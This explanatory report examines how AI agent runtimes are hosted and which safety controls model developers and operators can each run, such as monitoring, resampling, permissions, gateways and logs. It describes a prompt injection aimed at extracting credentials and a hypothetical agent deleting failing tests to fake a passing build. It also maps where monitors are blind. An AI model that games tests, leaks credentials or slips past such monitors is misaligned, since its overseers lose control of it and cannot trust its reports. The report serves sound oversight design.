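# Developer-hosted agent runtimes as a means of controlling AI agents

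## What is an agent runtime, and who can host it?

An agent runtime is the software and computing infrastructure that lets an AI model carry out a task through a series of actions. It includes the program that repeatedly calls the model, the isolated computer on which the model's code runs, the access keys for outside systems, and the record of everything the agent did. For some years, a business that wanted an agent had to assemble and run these parts itself. By 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the models, were also offering to host the runtime for their customers. Whoever hosts the runtime can watch the agent, limit what it may do and stop it, so the choice of host matters for safety as well as convenience.

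### From chatbot to agent

A large language model takes in text and produces text. A chatbot adds a thin layer of software through which a person types and the model replies, and nothing more happens until the person types again. If someone asks a chatbot why a program keeps crashing, it suggests a fix that the person then has to try, whereas an agent tries the fix itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt its way through tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment (for example, by creating files or acting on the web) with little to no human oversight.

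Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes how the company first opened its Claude models to outside programmers in 2023. A program sent a prompt, Claude returned a completion, and the program decided what to do next. To build an agent this way, a programmer had to write a loop that prompted the model for the next step, ran the tool the model named, fed back the result and repeated. A tool is any function that the model can request by name, such as "read this file". The model can only produce text that requests the file, and other software has to act on that text. Whoever operates that software can therefore inspect, change or refuse any action the agent requests.

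### The parts of a runtime

The harness is the software that runs this loop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses an older word, "scaffolding", for the tools and the code that joins them to the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) proposes a stricter test, under which a system must have four things while the task is running: a loop of reasoning, action and observation, an interface to tools, a way of managing context (the text that the model receives with each call), and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the harness has to choose what to keep, what to summarise and what to drop. It also handles errors, for instance by reporting a failed command so that the model can try something else.

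The code an agent writes has to run somewhere, and nobody can be sure beforehand that it is harmless. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment, usually a container or a virtual machine, that runs this code and holds the agent's files. If the agent deletes the wrong directory, it deletes a copy inside the sandbox. The host can also restrict which internet addresses the sandbox may reach. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes the sandbox, which sets the boundary that the system can enforce, from permissions, which determine what the agent may do inside that boundary without asking, and either can fail while the other works.

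Most useful agents also need to reach systems outside the sandbox, such as a ticket tracker or a payments service. A tool gateway stands between the agent and those systems, where it can check a request, log it, refuse it, or attach the credential that the outside system demands. Many gateways speak the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. A gateway for agents has to look closely at what it forwards. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, point out that a conventional gateway permits or denies a route, whereas the question with an agent is usually about the details of the call: whether it may email this recipient, or move this amount. (Both work for Aurite AI, whose own control system the paper describes.)

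Credentials belong in a credential store, a locked database of passwords and access tokens. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company moved them there. The company's first design put the harness, the session record and the sandbox in one container, with the credentials beside the code that Claude wrote. An attacker could attempt a prompt injection, which means planting text in something the agent will read in the hope that the model treats it as an instruction. To get the tokens, the attacker only had to persuade Claude to look in its own environment and reveal them. In the later design, a proxy outside the sandbox fetches the credential from the store and makes the MCP call, so the harness never receives the credential.

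The last part is the session log, which stores an agent's messages, tool calls and results during one task. The log keeps old material that the harness may drop from the model's context. Anthropic also uses the log to recover when a harness crashes. A new harness reads the log and continues from the last entry. The log matters for safety because it lets someone reconstruct, step by step, what an agent did while no one was watching.

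Writers disagree about where the harness ends. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists permissions and sandboxing among the concerns of harness engineering, while *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a report from the United Nations University, treats the environment as separate from the harness. The narrower definition works better for discussing hosting, since different companies can run the different parts. This was hard when Anthropic kept the parts in a single container. Customers who wanted Claude to work on their private networks had to link those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves. Once the parts were separated, each could be hosted in a different place.

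### An agent that repairs a failed build

Suppose a software company keeps its code on a git host, a service that stores the code along with every earlier version. When a programmer submits a change, a build server assembles the program and runs its tests. One night the build fails because a library the company uses has renamed a function in its latest release, and the company's code still uses the old name. The company has an agent whose job is to find the cause of such failures, fix it and open a change request (called a "pull request" on many git hosts), a proposed edit that a person must accept before it enters the main code.

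1. The build server reports the failure to the harness. The harness opens a session, writes the first entry in the session log, and sends the model the task and a list of tools.
2. The model requests the error log. That file sits on the build server, outside the sandbox, so the request goes to the tool gateway. The gateway checks that this agent may read build logs, takes the right token from the credential store and fetches the text. The harness adds the text to the session log and passes it to the model.
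3. The error names a file. The harness starts a sandbox with a copy of the code, and the model requests first the contents of the file and then an edit that puts in the new function name. The sandbox carries out both.
4. The model requests a test run. To run the tests, the sandbox must download the new library from a package registry, the public service that distributes it, and the network rules allow this. Two tests still fail, because the old name also occurs in a second file. The loop goes round again with another edit and another test run, and this time everything passes.
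5. The agent sends its edited copy to the git host, and the model asks the gateway to open the change request. The gateway attaches the credential and makes the call. The permissions let the agent open change requests but leave the merging to people.
6. In the morning a programmer reads the proposed edit and accepts it. The session log still holds every call and result from the night.

Companies already use agents for work of this sort. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) lists broken builds first among the tasks that unattended agents now handle, and Anthropic reports that Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, paired its debugging agent with a Claude agent that writes the patch and opens the pull request. Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) reports Anthropic's suggestion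 that a build-repair agent's list of permitted addresses might contain only the git host and the package registry.

### Developer, operator and end user

The developer is the company that trains and serves the model, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The operator is the business that builds or deploys an agent on that model, which in the example is the software company. An operator that buys a service from the developer is also the developer's customer. The end user is the person who gives the agent work or receives the result. In the example, this is the operator's employee, the programmer who reads the change request in the morning. With a shop's customer-service agent, it would be a member of the public, who may know nothing about either company.

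The industry's use of the word "developer" is confusing here. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) uses "developers" to mean the programmers who build on OpenAI's models, but this report groups those programmers with the operator.

Other firms can host individual parts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve Claude models through their own clouds. *Set up Claude Managed Agents*, from the network and hosting company Cloudflare, describes a setup where the agent loop runs at Anthropic and the sandboxes run at Cloudflare.

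### Who runs which part

When an agent works on a task for several hours, somebody has to keep its process running, save its progress, give it a workspace, contain the code it writes, hold its keys and keep its records. The table shows the main ways of dividing that work.

| Arrangement | Model | Harness, credential store and session log | Sandbox | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model API only | Developer | Customer | Customer | A customer's own loop on Anthropic's Messages API |
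| Hosted harness, customer's sandbox | Developer | Developer | Customer | Claude Managed Agents with self-hosted sandboxes |
| Developer hosts everything | Developer | Developer | Developer | OpenAI's Agents API with an OpenAI-hosted sandbox |
| Customer hosts everything but the model | Developer or a cloud provider | Customer | Customer | Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents |
| Customer runs an open-weight model | Customer | Customer | Customer | A published model on the customer's own hardware |

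An API is an interface through which one program calls another. With the model API alone, the customer sends text and gets text back, as in 2023, and supplies everything else. The customer doesn't have to write all of that from scratch, because Anthropic and OpenAI both publish kits that contain a ready-made harness. OpenAI has also added support for sandboxes to its kit (*The next evolution of the Agents SDK*, 2026). The customer still runs the kit, so the arrangement stays in the first row.

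When the developer hosts the harness and the customer supplies the sandbox, each command has to pass from one to the other. According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, Anthropic puts the session in a queue, and a program on the customer's machine, the worker, picks it up. Claude, running on Anthropic's side, then requests tool calls, and the worker runs each one locally and sends back the result. In the build example, the tests would run on the software company's own servers, but Anthropic would still receive their output, since the model needs it to choose the next step. OpenAI's service offers the same division. OpenAI's *Architecture* explains that an agent that only answers questions or calls outside services can do without a sandbox.

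In the fully hosted arrangement, the customer describes the agent and sends it work, and the developer runs everything else. Google's version combines a managed sandbox with Google's Antigravity harness, according to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*. Part of the appeal is that the developer maintains the harness. Harnesses are built on assumptions about a model's weaknesses, and these go out of date. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it neared its context limit, so it added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, which made the resets unnecessary. A customer with its own harness has to notice such changes itself.

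The reverse arrangement, in which the customer hosts everything but the model, is the newest to be offered as a packaged product. Anthropic opened it as a private beta on 12 November 2026. The customer runs a server, a database for the session history, and the workers that execute the agent's commands. *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that customers had been able to supply their own sandboxes since May, but the loop and the session history had stayed with Anthropic. The developer is now in nearly the same position as when it provides only the model API, because it receives requests to the model and runs nothing else. The main difference is that the developer wrote the software the customer runs.

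An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download. A customer with the hardware can run such a model alongside its own harness and sandbox, so that no part of the agent depends on a machine the developer controls.

### Control, and the question of hosting

Researchers use "AI control" for safety measures meant to limit harm even if the model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developer did not intend. These measures are a safeguard in case alignment work, which tries to give the model the right goals, has failed. The *Singapore Consensus* uses "control" more broadly, for any monitoring of a finished system combined with intervention when necessary.

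Suppose the build agent proposes to delete the failing tests to get a passing result more quickly. Monitoring means that an automated system or a person reviews the agent's actions, one at a time or across a whole session. It might catch the proposed deletion. Permissions are rules for which actions the agent may take, which need approval and which the runtime refuses. A rule could forbid the agent to delete any test file. Resampling means having the model generate its next action again when the first one looks suspicious. Because models generate text partly at random, the second attempt may well be a legitimate fix. The harness can discard the first before the sandbox executes it.

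None of this requires the developer to be the host, since an operator can write the rules and read the logs itself. But operators differ in skill and attention, and Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* warns that a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can leave even a well-trained model open to exploitation. A developer that runs the harness for thousands of customers could apply the same checks to all of them, including those who would never have set any up. It would also hold their session logs and often their credentials, and customers would depend on it to keep their agents working. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* notes that managed services make agents easier to deploy but limit where the agents run and how they reach sensitive data.

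## Why would a model developer want to run the safety controls itself?

Anthropic and OpenAI sell hosting mainly as a way to ship an agent sooner, since the customer doesn't have to build a runtime first. Customers seem to want agents for similar reasons. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) asked people with working agents why they had built them. Of the 66 who answered, 80% named higher productivity and 12% named reducing risk. Safety is therefore at most one of a host's motives, since a developer that had never thought about misalignment would still have good commercial reasons to offer hosting.

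There is a safety argument for hosting all the same. It has four premises:

1. Some agents will act against what their users intend.
2. A safety control prevents harm only where somebody actually runs it.
3. Many operators lack the skill, the staff or the incentive to run controls well.
4. One developer can run the same controls for many operators and update them all at once.

If all four hold, more agents will work under functioning controls when the developer runs the controls than when each operator arranges its own. This is a claim about averages, so a few very careful operators don't refute it. A cloud company or a security firm could also run controls for many operators, but the developer has the advantage of knowing the model, which the operator can't inspect.

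### Do agents act against their users' intentions?

An agent might do so because the model has goals of its own, because an attacker has taken it over by prompt injection, or because it has made a mistake. Examples of attacks and mistakes are easy to find. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and lists known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of them. Most of the documented incidents involved prompt injection in agents that operate a web browser.

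Evidence of agents' mistakes comes from *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 18 people who use agents to write software and surveyed another 115. One interviewee's agent, working in a confined environment, asked to delete the entire C drive. The same person had also approved an action and then watched the agent do something other than what they expected. In the survey, 62.6% expressed doubt about whether agents took the actions they claimed.

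The premise is only that some agents go wrong, which seems safe to assume. None of these cases shows a model with hidden goals, but a rule that stops an agent from wiping a drive works the same way whatever causes the agent to try.

### Controls that exist but don't work

A permission prompt only helps if the user reads it. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 people about these prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had grown less careful over time. These are self-reports, so the real habits are probably worse. One interviewee said that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

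Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. That number is hard to interpret alone, because most of the requests may have been harmless. They also describe a more informative experiment by Yan, in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Participants either approved actions one by one, relied on an automated reviewer, or wrote rules in advance. The written rules blocked the least overreach. When people could decide beforehand, they mostly chose "ask me", and they tended to say yes when the agent asked, so most of the overreach had explicit human approval.

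People do save their attention for actions that look dangerous. In the survey, 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56.1% would never give an agent full administrator rights. Programmers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise described setting lists of forbidden actions, planning the work with the agent and then watching it run.

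So the second premise holds, and it also counts against some hosted controls. If the host forwards each request to the same tired programmer, it only changes where the approval prompt appears. An automated monitor avoids the problem because its reviews don't depend on a person who gets fatigued.

### What operators and vendors do in practice

The argument depends mostly on the claim that many operators can't or won't run controls, and the evidence for that claim is mixed. The best official figures come from the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), conducted between August and December 2025. A summary on the business advice site nibusinessinfo, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, reports that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that only 24% of those had cyber security measures in place for its risks. The figure for companies with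 working agents could be much higher, because the question covered AI in general and the 31% includes businesses that were only considering AI and had little reason to have such measures yet.

Commercial surveys cover agents directly, but the firms behind them often sell products or services to fix the problems they report. Deloitte found that about 80% of the organisations it surveyed lacked mature governance for agents, such as clear limits on what an agent may decide alone, real-time monitoring and audit trails, though "mature" is a high standard and Deloitte sells advice on meeting it. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), commissioned by the software company AvePoint, surveyed 750 enterprise leaders and found that 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. The Paypers reports that in a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body,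 66% of respondents had set guardrails on what agents may do, while 82% of enterprises had agents they didn't know about. These findings can both be true because a company can't apply its guardrails to agents it doesn't know about. A hosted runtime would help with such agents only if the people who set them up had used it.

Vendors, the companies that sell finished agents or tools for building them, often publish little about safety. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of their 30 agents and found none for 135 of the 240 fields. Nine agents had no documented guardrails, only nine had documented sandboxing, and 25 disclosed no results from internal safety testing. Some controls may exist without being documented, and only four companies gave substantive comments when the researchers asked for corrections. Still, an operator choosing among these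 products would often have no way to know which safety controls it was getting.

Staufer and colleagues found that consumer agents tend to have built-in guardrails, while platforms for building business agents generally offer them as optional modules that the customer must switch on. OpenAI's AgentKit was one such platform, so a developer can own both the model and the platform and still leave much of the safety work to its customers. Hosting lets a developer apply controls centrally, but the developer still has to decide to apply them, including to customers who would prefer fewer interruptions.

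Pan and colleagues give the best evidence on the other side, because few of the teams they studied look negligent. They ran 20 case studies and received 306 survey responses between April and November 2025, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use. The teams limited what their agents could do on their own. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Interviewed teams gave agents read-only access, tested the agents' changes in sandboxes, or released the agents first to employees, who could catch errors before they did much harm.

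But the interviewees put quality and correctness ahead of security, which they treated as something that followed from a restricted design. When practitioners ranked their main challenges, 38% put technical performance first and 3% put governance first. Meanwhile, 69% of the systems retrieved confidential data. The sample leans towards successful projects and the researchers' own contacts, so it probably shows the better operators.

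Those short limits on unattended steps are also less reassuring because hosted runtimes are in large part meant for long unattended tasks, such as the build-repair agent's overnight work. An operator that goes from five unattended steps to five hundred gives up the safeguard these teams relied on most, and it will need monitoring that it may never have had to build.

Operators may lack the incentive to control their agents as well as the skill. An operator bears the loss if its agent deletes the operator's own database, but it may not if the agent overloads someone else's website or misleads a member of the public, so it has less reason to prevent those harms. Some operators also intend harm. A fraudster who runs an agent to carry out scams won't install a monitor to catch it, so any control has to come from someone else.

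### One developer, many customers

Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents they studied relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so three developers could in principle apply safety controls across most of the market. A developer that hosts the harness can add a check against a newly discovered attack and have it running on every customer's agent within a day. When operators run their own harnesses, each one has to notice the update and install it.

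This reach has gaps. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among model suppliers, and Pan and colleagues found that 59% of deployed systems combined several models. When those models come from different developers, each developer may see only its own share of the work. Uniform updates can also break customers' agents. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because newer ones broke their agents. A new safety rule could also break a legitimate nightly job at every customer that runs one. Such a shared failure is one of the wider risks of depending on one host.

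The better reason for serving many customers from one place is that some harms only show up across agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of price collusion, which takes several agents, each of which may look innocent alone. Similarly, one agent moving money or data quickly may be harmless, while many doing it together can bring down a server or a market. Even an excellent security team at a single operator can't see that pattern, because the other agents belong to someone else.

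### What a host can see

Before the hosted products of 2026 existed, Chan and colleagues worked out what a company in the host's position could do. They define "visibility" as information about who uses agents, and where, why and how. They assess three kinds of measure for obtaining it.

An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output that shows an agent is involved, and possibly which one. It might be a watermark in an image or a header on a request to a website. Its designer has to choose which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it points to one particular agent. It can also link to an "agent card" that lists details such as the underlying model, the agent's permissions and goals, and the people responsible for it. A regulator that hears of an agent running financial scams can match the identifier to the card and ask the company serving the agent to investigate or shut the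 agent down.

Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen and can hold up a suspicious one, much as a bank freezes a card until the customer confirms a payment. It suits clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools, because the monitor has to decide at once. Unlike activity logs, it doesn't require anyone to store the data afterwards. Activity logs help investigators reconstruct an incident, as session logs do, but they can also reveal harms that no monitor could catch in real time, such as bias in a hiring agent that appears only after hundreds of decisions.

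Safety controls are easiest to run when one company runs the agents and serves them to users, since it already sees the agents' inputs and outputs. Chan and colleagues also include companies that serve only the model, so much of what they propose could work without a fully hosted runtime. The controls are harder to run when users download a model and run it themselves, or assemble an agent from several suppliers' parts.

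| Measure | One company serves the agent or model | The operator runs everything |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | The serving company attaches them | The operator adds them, and outside services may insist on them |
| Real-time monitoring | The serving company can watch and interrupt all the activity it serves | Each outside service sees only the requests it receives |
| Activity logs | The serving company can keep one record | The operator and the outside services hold separate pieces |

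In the decentralised case, Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could notice very large deployments and ask for proof that the customer has visibility measures in place. Providers of tools and services, such as banks, could refuse agents that lack a trusted identifier. Both checks would miss some agents, because a small deployment won't stand out and an agent can avoid a bank's programming interface by using the website as a person would. The checks could also push everyone towards a few approved suppliers and let cloud companies watch a large part of society, so Chan and colleagues suggest voluntary standards and free open-source identifiers as a less restrictive option. They don't recommend introducing any of the measures immediately.

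Identifiers for agents were not yet widely used by the end of 2025. Of the 30 agents in the Index, seven published stable details that websites could use to recognise them, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that websites could verify where they came from. OpenAI hosts that agent itself, which fits the argument for central control, though it is a single example so far.

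### The case for leaving control with the operator

An operator knows what normal activity looks like in its own company. If the build-repair agent suddenly downloads a library from an address it has never used, the developer may think it's an attack, while a programmer at the company knows that the team changed suppliers last week. An action can also look routine from outside but be one that this company would never allow. A host has to understand the task to judge whether a request fits it. Salerno and colleagues found that people rely heavily on this kind of knowledge: 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and 63.6% looked harder at unexpected ones.

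The model developer often can't tell whether the agent succeeded. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed used an agent to help clinicians get approval from insurers, and learned of mistakes through financial losses or delays for patients. Those consequences reach the operator weeks later and don't appear in any session log. The operator also bears most of the damage, so it has a strong reason to care about errors in its own systems, even if it doesn't care about harm to others. Many operators can also build their own harness. Seventeen of the 20 case-study teams had done so, in some cases because company security policy ruled out outside libraries.

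The developer also has a conflict of interest, because AI control guards against faults in its own model. If only the developer runs the monitor and reads the results, the company with the most to lose from finding a fault also decides whether one has been found. An operator or outside auditor doesn't have the same incentive to overlook faults.

Operators also have legal duties that they can't hand to a supplier. The EU's AI Act calls a business that uses an AI system under its own authority a "deployer". (Chan and colleagues use the word for the company that runs a system and serves it to users, which is often the developer.) Article 26 covers deployers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Once those rules apply, a deployer will have to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, monitor the system, and suspend its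 use if it appears to present a serious risk. It will also have to keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. An operator that builds its own hiring agent on a developer's model may also count as the system's provider, which has heavier duties. These duties probably wouldn't apply to the build-repair agent, but the operator of a high-risk system can't meet them by trusting controls it has no means to inspect.

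These objections show that a developer could not run all the controls alone. They are much weaker against a developer that runs some of them, because the operator's extra knowledge is almost all about its own business, while the developer's is almost all about the model and its other customers.

### Dividing the work

It would be sensible to divide the controls according to what each party knows. The developer would supply safe defaults, such as a sandbox that is on unless the customer turns it off. It would also watch for known attacks, signs that its model is evading oversight, and patterns across customers. The operator would decide what each agent is for, which systems it may reach, and which actions need a person's approval, and from whom. For the build-repair agent, the software company would limit changes to one repository and let only its programmers merge them, while the developer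 would monitor the model for deleting failing tests or searching for credentials.

Each side would have to share information it often keeps private. Staufer and colleagues observe that a platform and its customer build a business agent together, and that neither can fully see what the other contributed. The operator would need to describe the agent's purpose and limits, much as an agent card does, so that the developer's monitor can compare the agent's actions with that description. The developer would need to give the operator its alerts and the session log, and explain in general terms what its monitor checks.

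The developer and the operator will still disagree at times. One workable rule is that the operator may make any control stricter, but may loosen only those that protect the operator alone. Some cases will be hard even under this rule. For example, a security firm whose agents attack clients' systems with permission would set off almost any monitor, though all of its work might be legitimate. Chan and colleagues suggest that users could ask for a human to review any intervention against their agent. The developer would then need staff who can tell authorized attacks from malicious ones, possibly in the middle of the night and partway through a client's test.

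## Which controls need a hosted runtime, and which need only the model API?

A developer can apply some controls through the model API alone, because every agent has to return to the model for its next step. Other controls require control over the runtime around the model. Which kind a control is depends on what the company running each part of the runtime can observe, what it can prevent, and what it has to take on trust.

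### The model API alone

When a developer provides only the API, it exchanges text with the customer, whose own software runs the tools. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Claude receives a description of each tool and its inputs (a schema) and later the result that the customer's code returns, but never the code behind the tool. If the build-repair agent has a tool called "run tests", Anthropic can read the tool's description and the result, but it can't tell whether any tests ran.

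A developer that controls only the model API can still prevent a good deal. It can refuse to produce the next action, and Anthropic labels such refusals with the policy category that triggered them. It can also stop serving the customer. An agent without a model can't choose another action, although a command that has already started will run to its end. The operator's own software also keeps running, and the operator may quickly connect it to another developer's model.

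The developer has to trust the customer's account of what happened earlier in a session. The API is stateless by default, meaning it keeps no memory of a conversation, so the customer sends the whole history with each request. A request late in a session may therefore contain dozens of earlier steps, but the customer's harness may have shortened that history. Earlier replies also don't have to come from Claude, since Anthropic allows "synthetic assistant messages" that the customer wrote. These have ordinary uses, such as showing the model an example of a good answer.

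The one exception is tools that Anthropic can run on its own servers, sometimes several times within one request. These cover web search, fetching web pages, code execution and searching for tools. For those actions, Anthropic has the real results and could decline to act. A customer that never bought a hosted runtime may therefore already have part of its agent running on the developer's servers. But Anthropic says the vast majority of tool use involves tools that customers define and run themselves.

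### What Anthropic could observe of its customers' agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how much a provider cannot see through the model API alone. The company studied traffic on its public API alongside Claude Code, its own coding agent. It sampled 998,481 tool calls at random from the API, and Claude scored each one's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10 after reading the call with its accompanying instructions and conversation history. Anthropic judged each call separately because it had no reliable way to link requests into sessions.

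By these judgments, 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. But Anthropic couldn't tell whether a financial trade Claude ordered took place, or whether someone at the customer's office reviewed it first. It believed many of the calls that looked like data theft were security tests, but couldn't confirm this. Claude also sometimes identified a human where there was none, so the figures for human involvement are upper bounds.

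With Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and measure how long the agent worked before stopping. The median was around 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic also found that new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, and it could sort the interruptions by cause. It couldn't have gotten these numbers from single API calls, because they depend on what happened before and after each call. But Claude Code is only one product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software engineering.

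Claude Code normally runs on the user's own computer, but Anthropic could link its requests without hosting it because Anthropic wrote the harness. An operator's harness could likewise attach a session number to every request it sends, and Anthropic suggests that the industry work on ways to link requests without sacrificing privacy. But a careless operator would leave the number out and a dishonest one could make it up, so voluntary labels would work best for the operators who need the least supervision.

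### The harness

The company that runs the harness receives every tool call before it runs. It also has a record of the actual order of the steps, including failed attempts and material that the harness later dropped from the model's context. It can hold a call, send it to a person for approval, remove a tool, or end the loop. A hosted session can wait overnight for a reviewer, whereas the customer's program would treat an eight-hour API request as a broken connection.

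When a tool call is executed outside the harness, the harness's host depends on whoever executes it. *Linglong Agent Service* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes a runtime in which one central service handles the model calls and the history while other machines handle files and commands. Some tools run only in the caller's own program, which has to execute them and return the results correctly. The same is true of a hosted harness when the customer owns the sandbox. If the customer's machine reports that all the tests passed, the session log will record that they did, whether or not that is true.

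Even honest reports are incomplete. A tool call such as "run the tests" is a single line in the harness, but on the computer it starts programs, opens files and perhaps contacts a package registry. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) presents a system that checks this activity through "system calls", the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things like open a file. On software-repair tasks much like the nightly build job, the system made an average of 28,167 decisions per task. Most of this activity leaves no trace in the messages between model and tools. If a test script deletes a file and then prints its usual output, the harness receives no sign of the deletion.

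### The sandbox

Whoever runs the sandbox can observe what the agent's code does, however the agent describes it. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts a monitor at the edge of a virtual machine, where tool calls, typed commands and scripts the agent has just written all appear as file and network operations. The monitor doesn't need the agent's cooperation, so it works even when the agent's software is closed-source.

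A monitor in the sandbox receives a file path, a destination and some data, but not the purpose of the operation. Deleting a test file looks the same whether the programmer asked for it or the agent is getting rid of an inconvenient failure. Joos and Pradel address this by giving their reviewing model the task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason along with the operation. This combines information from the harness and the sandbox, which is easy when one company runs both. If different companies run them, they have to agree on what information to share.

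Undoing an action is also most realistic in the sandbox. Hempel and colleagues write the agent's file changes to a separate layer on top of the originals, so the agent can keep working and a reviewer can later apply or discard the layer. Requests to outside systems are harder to handle because nobody can recall them once they are sent. If the agent only needs confirmation that a request succeeded, the monitor can hold the request and return a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real response, as when it downloads a library, someone has to approve or reject the request before it goes out. A discarded change also stays in the model's context, so the monitor has to tell the agent that the change never took effect. Zhang and Jiang's undo feature is similarly limited. It reverses edits made with the built-in file tools but not arbitrary commands or effects on external systems.

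The host of a sandbox has to trust that the isolation holds and that outside services do what they report. Both research systems also assume that the company serving the model is honest. Customers already make that assumption when they use the model, but they rely on it much more when the same company also runs the sandbox.

### The tool gateway

A tool gateway handles fewer events than a sandbox, and they come in a form that people can write rules about, such as opening a change request on a particular repository or sending an email to a particular address. Its host can refuse a call or hold it for approval. A refusal is effective as long as only the gateway has the credential, because the outside system won't accept a call without it. Oswal and Cadeddu add a stop switch that their service checks at every authorisation, so revoking an agent takes effect at its next action rather than when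 its credential expires.

The gateway can enforce only the rules that someone has written, and even a correctly applied rule can lead to a wrong decision if the information behind it is wrong. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing such rules, describes a case where the monitor correctly follows its rule for looking up addresses, but a compromised directory returns the wrong one.

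The gateway's host also can't see work that stays inside the sandbox, or traffic that leaves without passing through the gateway. In the hosted service that Anthropic describes, the setup connects a repository's access token to the sandbox's copy of the code, so that the agent can push changes without handling the token. Those pushes leave from the sandbox and don't pass through the proxy that makes MCP calls. A rule about which branches the agent may push to would have to be enforced at the sandbox's network boundary or at the git host.

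### The session log

A log gives its holder the whole sequence of an agent's steps, which a monitor needs to judge behaviour that only makes sense over time, but it can't prevent any of those steps. The holder also has to trust the harness, which writes the log. Anything the harness doesn't detect is missing from the log, so several thousand file operations may appear only as "tests passed".

Customers also need to be able to tell whether someone changed the record afterwards. Oswal and Cadeddu sign each entry and chain it to the one before, and customers can check an exported copy with an independent tool. They concede that an operator with access to both the database and the signing system could rewrite the history and sign it again. Only someone with an earlier export could then prove the change. They also report that one of their verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while its status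 showed as ready, so customers have good reason to test a host's records from time to time.

### Resampling and monitoring

Resampling means having the model produce its next action again. It requires control over the model's output, which the developer already has through the API, so it works for every customer, including one that hosts everything except the model. The developer can't take a reply back after delivery, so it has to hold each one until the check is finished, and the customer can't watch the text appear word by word. An operator can also resample by sending the same request again.

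Monitoring can be done partly through the model API alone. Everything the model writes, including scripts, passes through the API, so a monitor there can detect an action that is clearly bad from the text itself. The previous section suggested that the developer watch for models that delete failing tests. The developer can do much of this without hosting the runtime, because the deletion will usually appear in the model's output as a command or line of code.

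Problems that don't originate in the model's output are harder to detect through the API. The developer can see a malicious library, a tool that does more than its description states, or a false test result only through text that the customer's software sends back, and may not see it at all. Sequences of actions are also hard to judge. The build agent normally reads customer records and contacts outside addresses, but the combination may deserve a closer look, and the two actions may appear in requests that the developer can't connect. A hosted harness lets the developer connect them, but checking the results against what happened also requires a hosted sandbox.

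For AI control in the narrow sense, where the concern is the model itself, the API is a better place to monitor from than it may seem. Hosting the runtime adds more protection against outside attacks and accidents, because the important information is often in the environment.

### Why permissions need a separate checkpoint

An operator can write "never merge a change yourself" in the agent's instructions, but the instruction can't force the model to comply. A permission is enforceable when the agent can reach a resource only through a checkpoint.

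Many operators check tool calls inside the agent's own program, using a policy library, which is ready-made code that compares each call with a set of rules before passing it on. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a monitor of this kind, FORGE, built in where the agent invokes its tools. This placement lets the monitor take into account which model call produced a message and which approvals support an action. A gateway that receives only the finished request would have to get that information from somewhere else.

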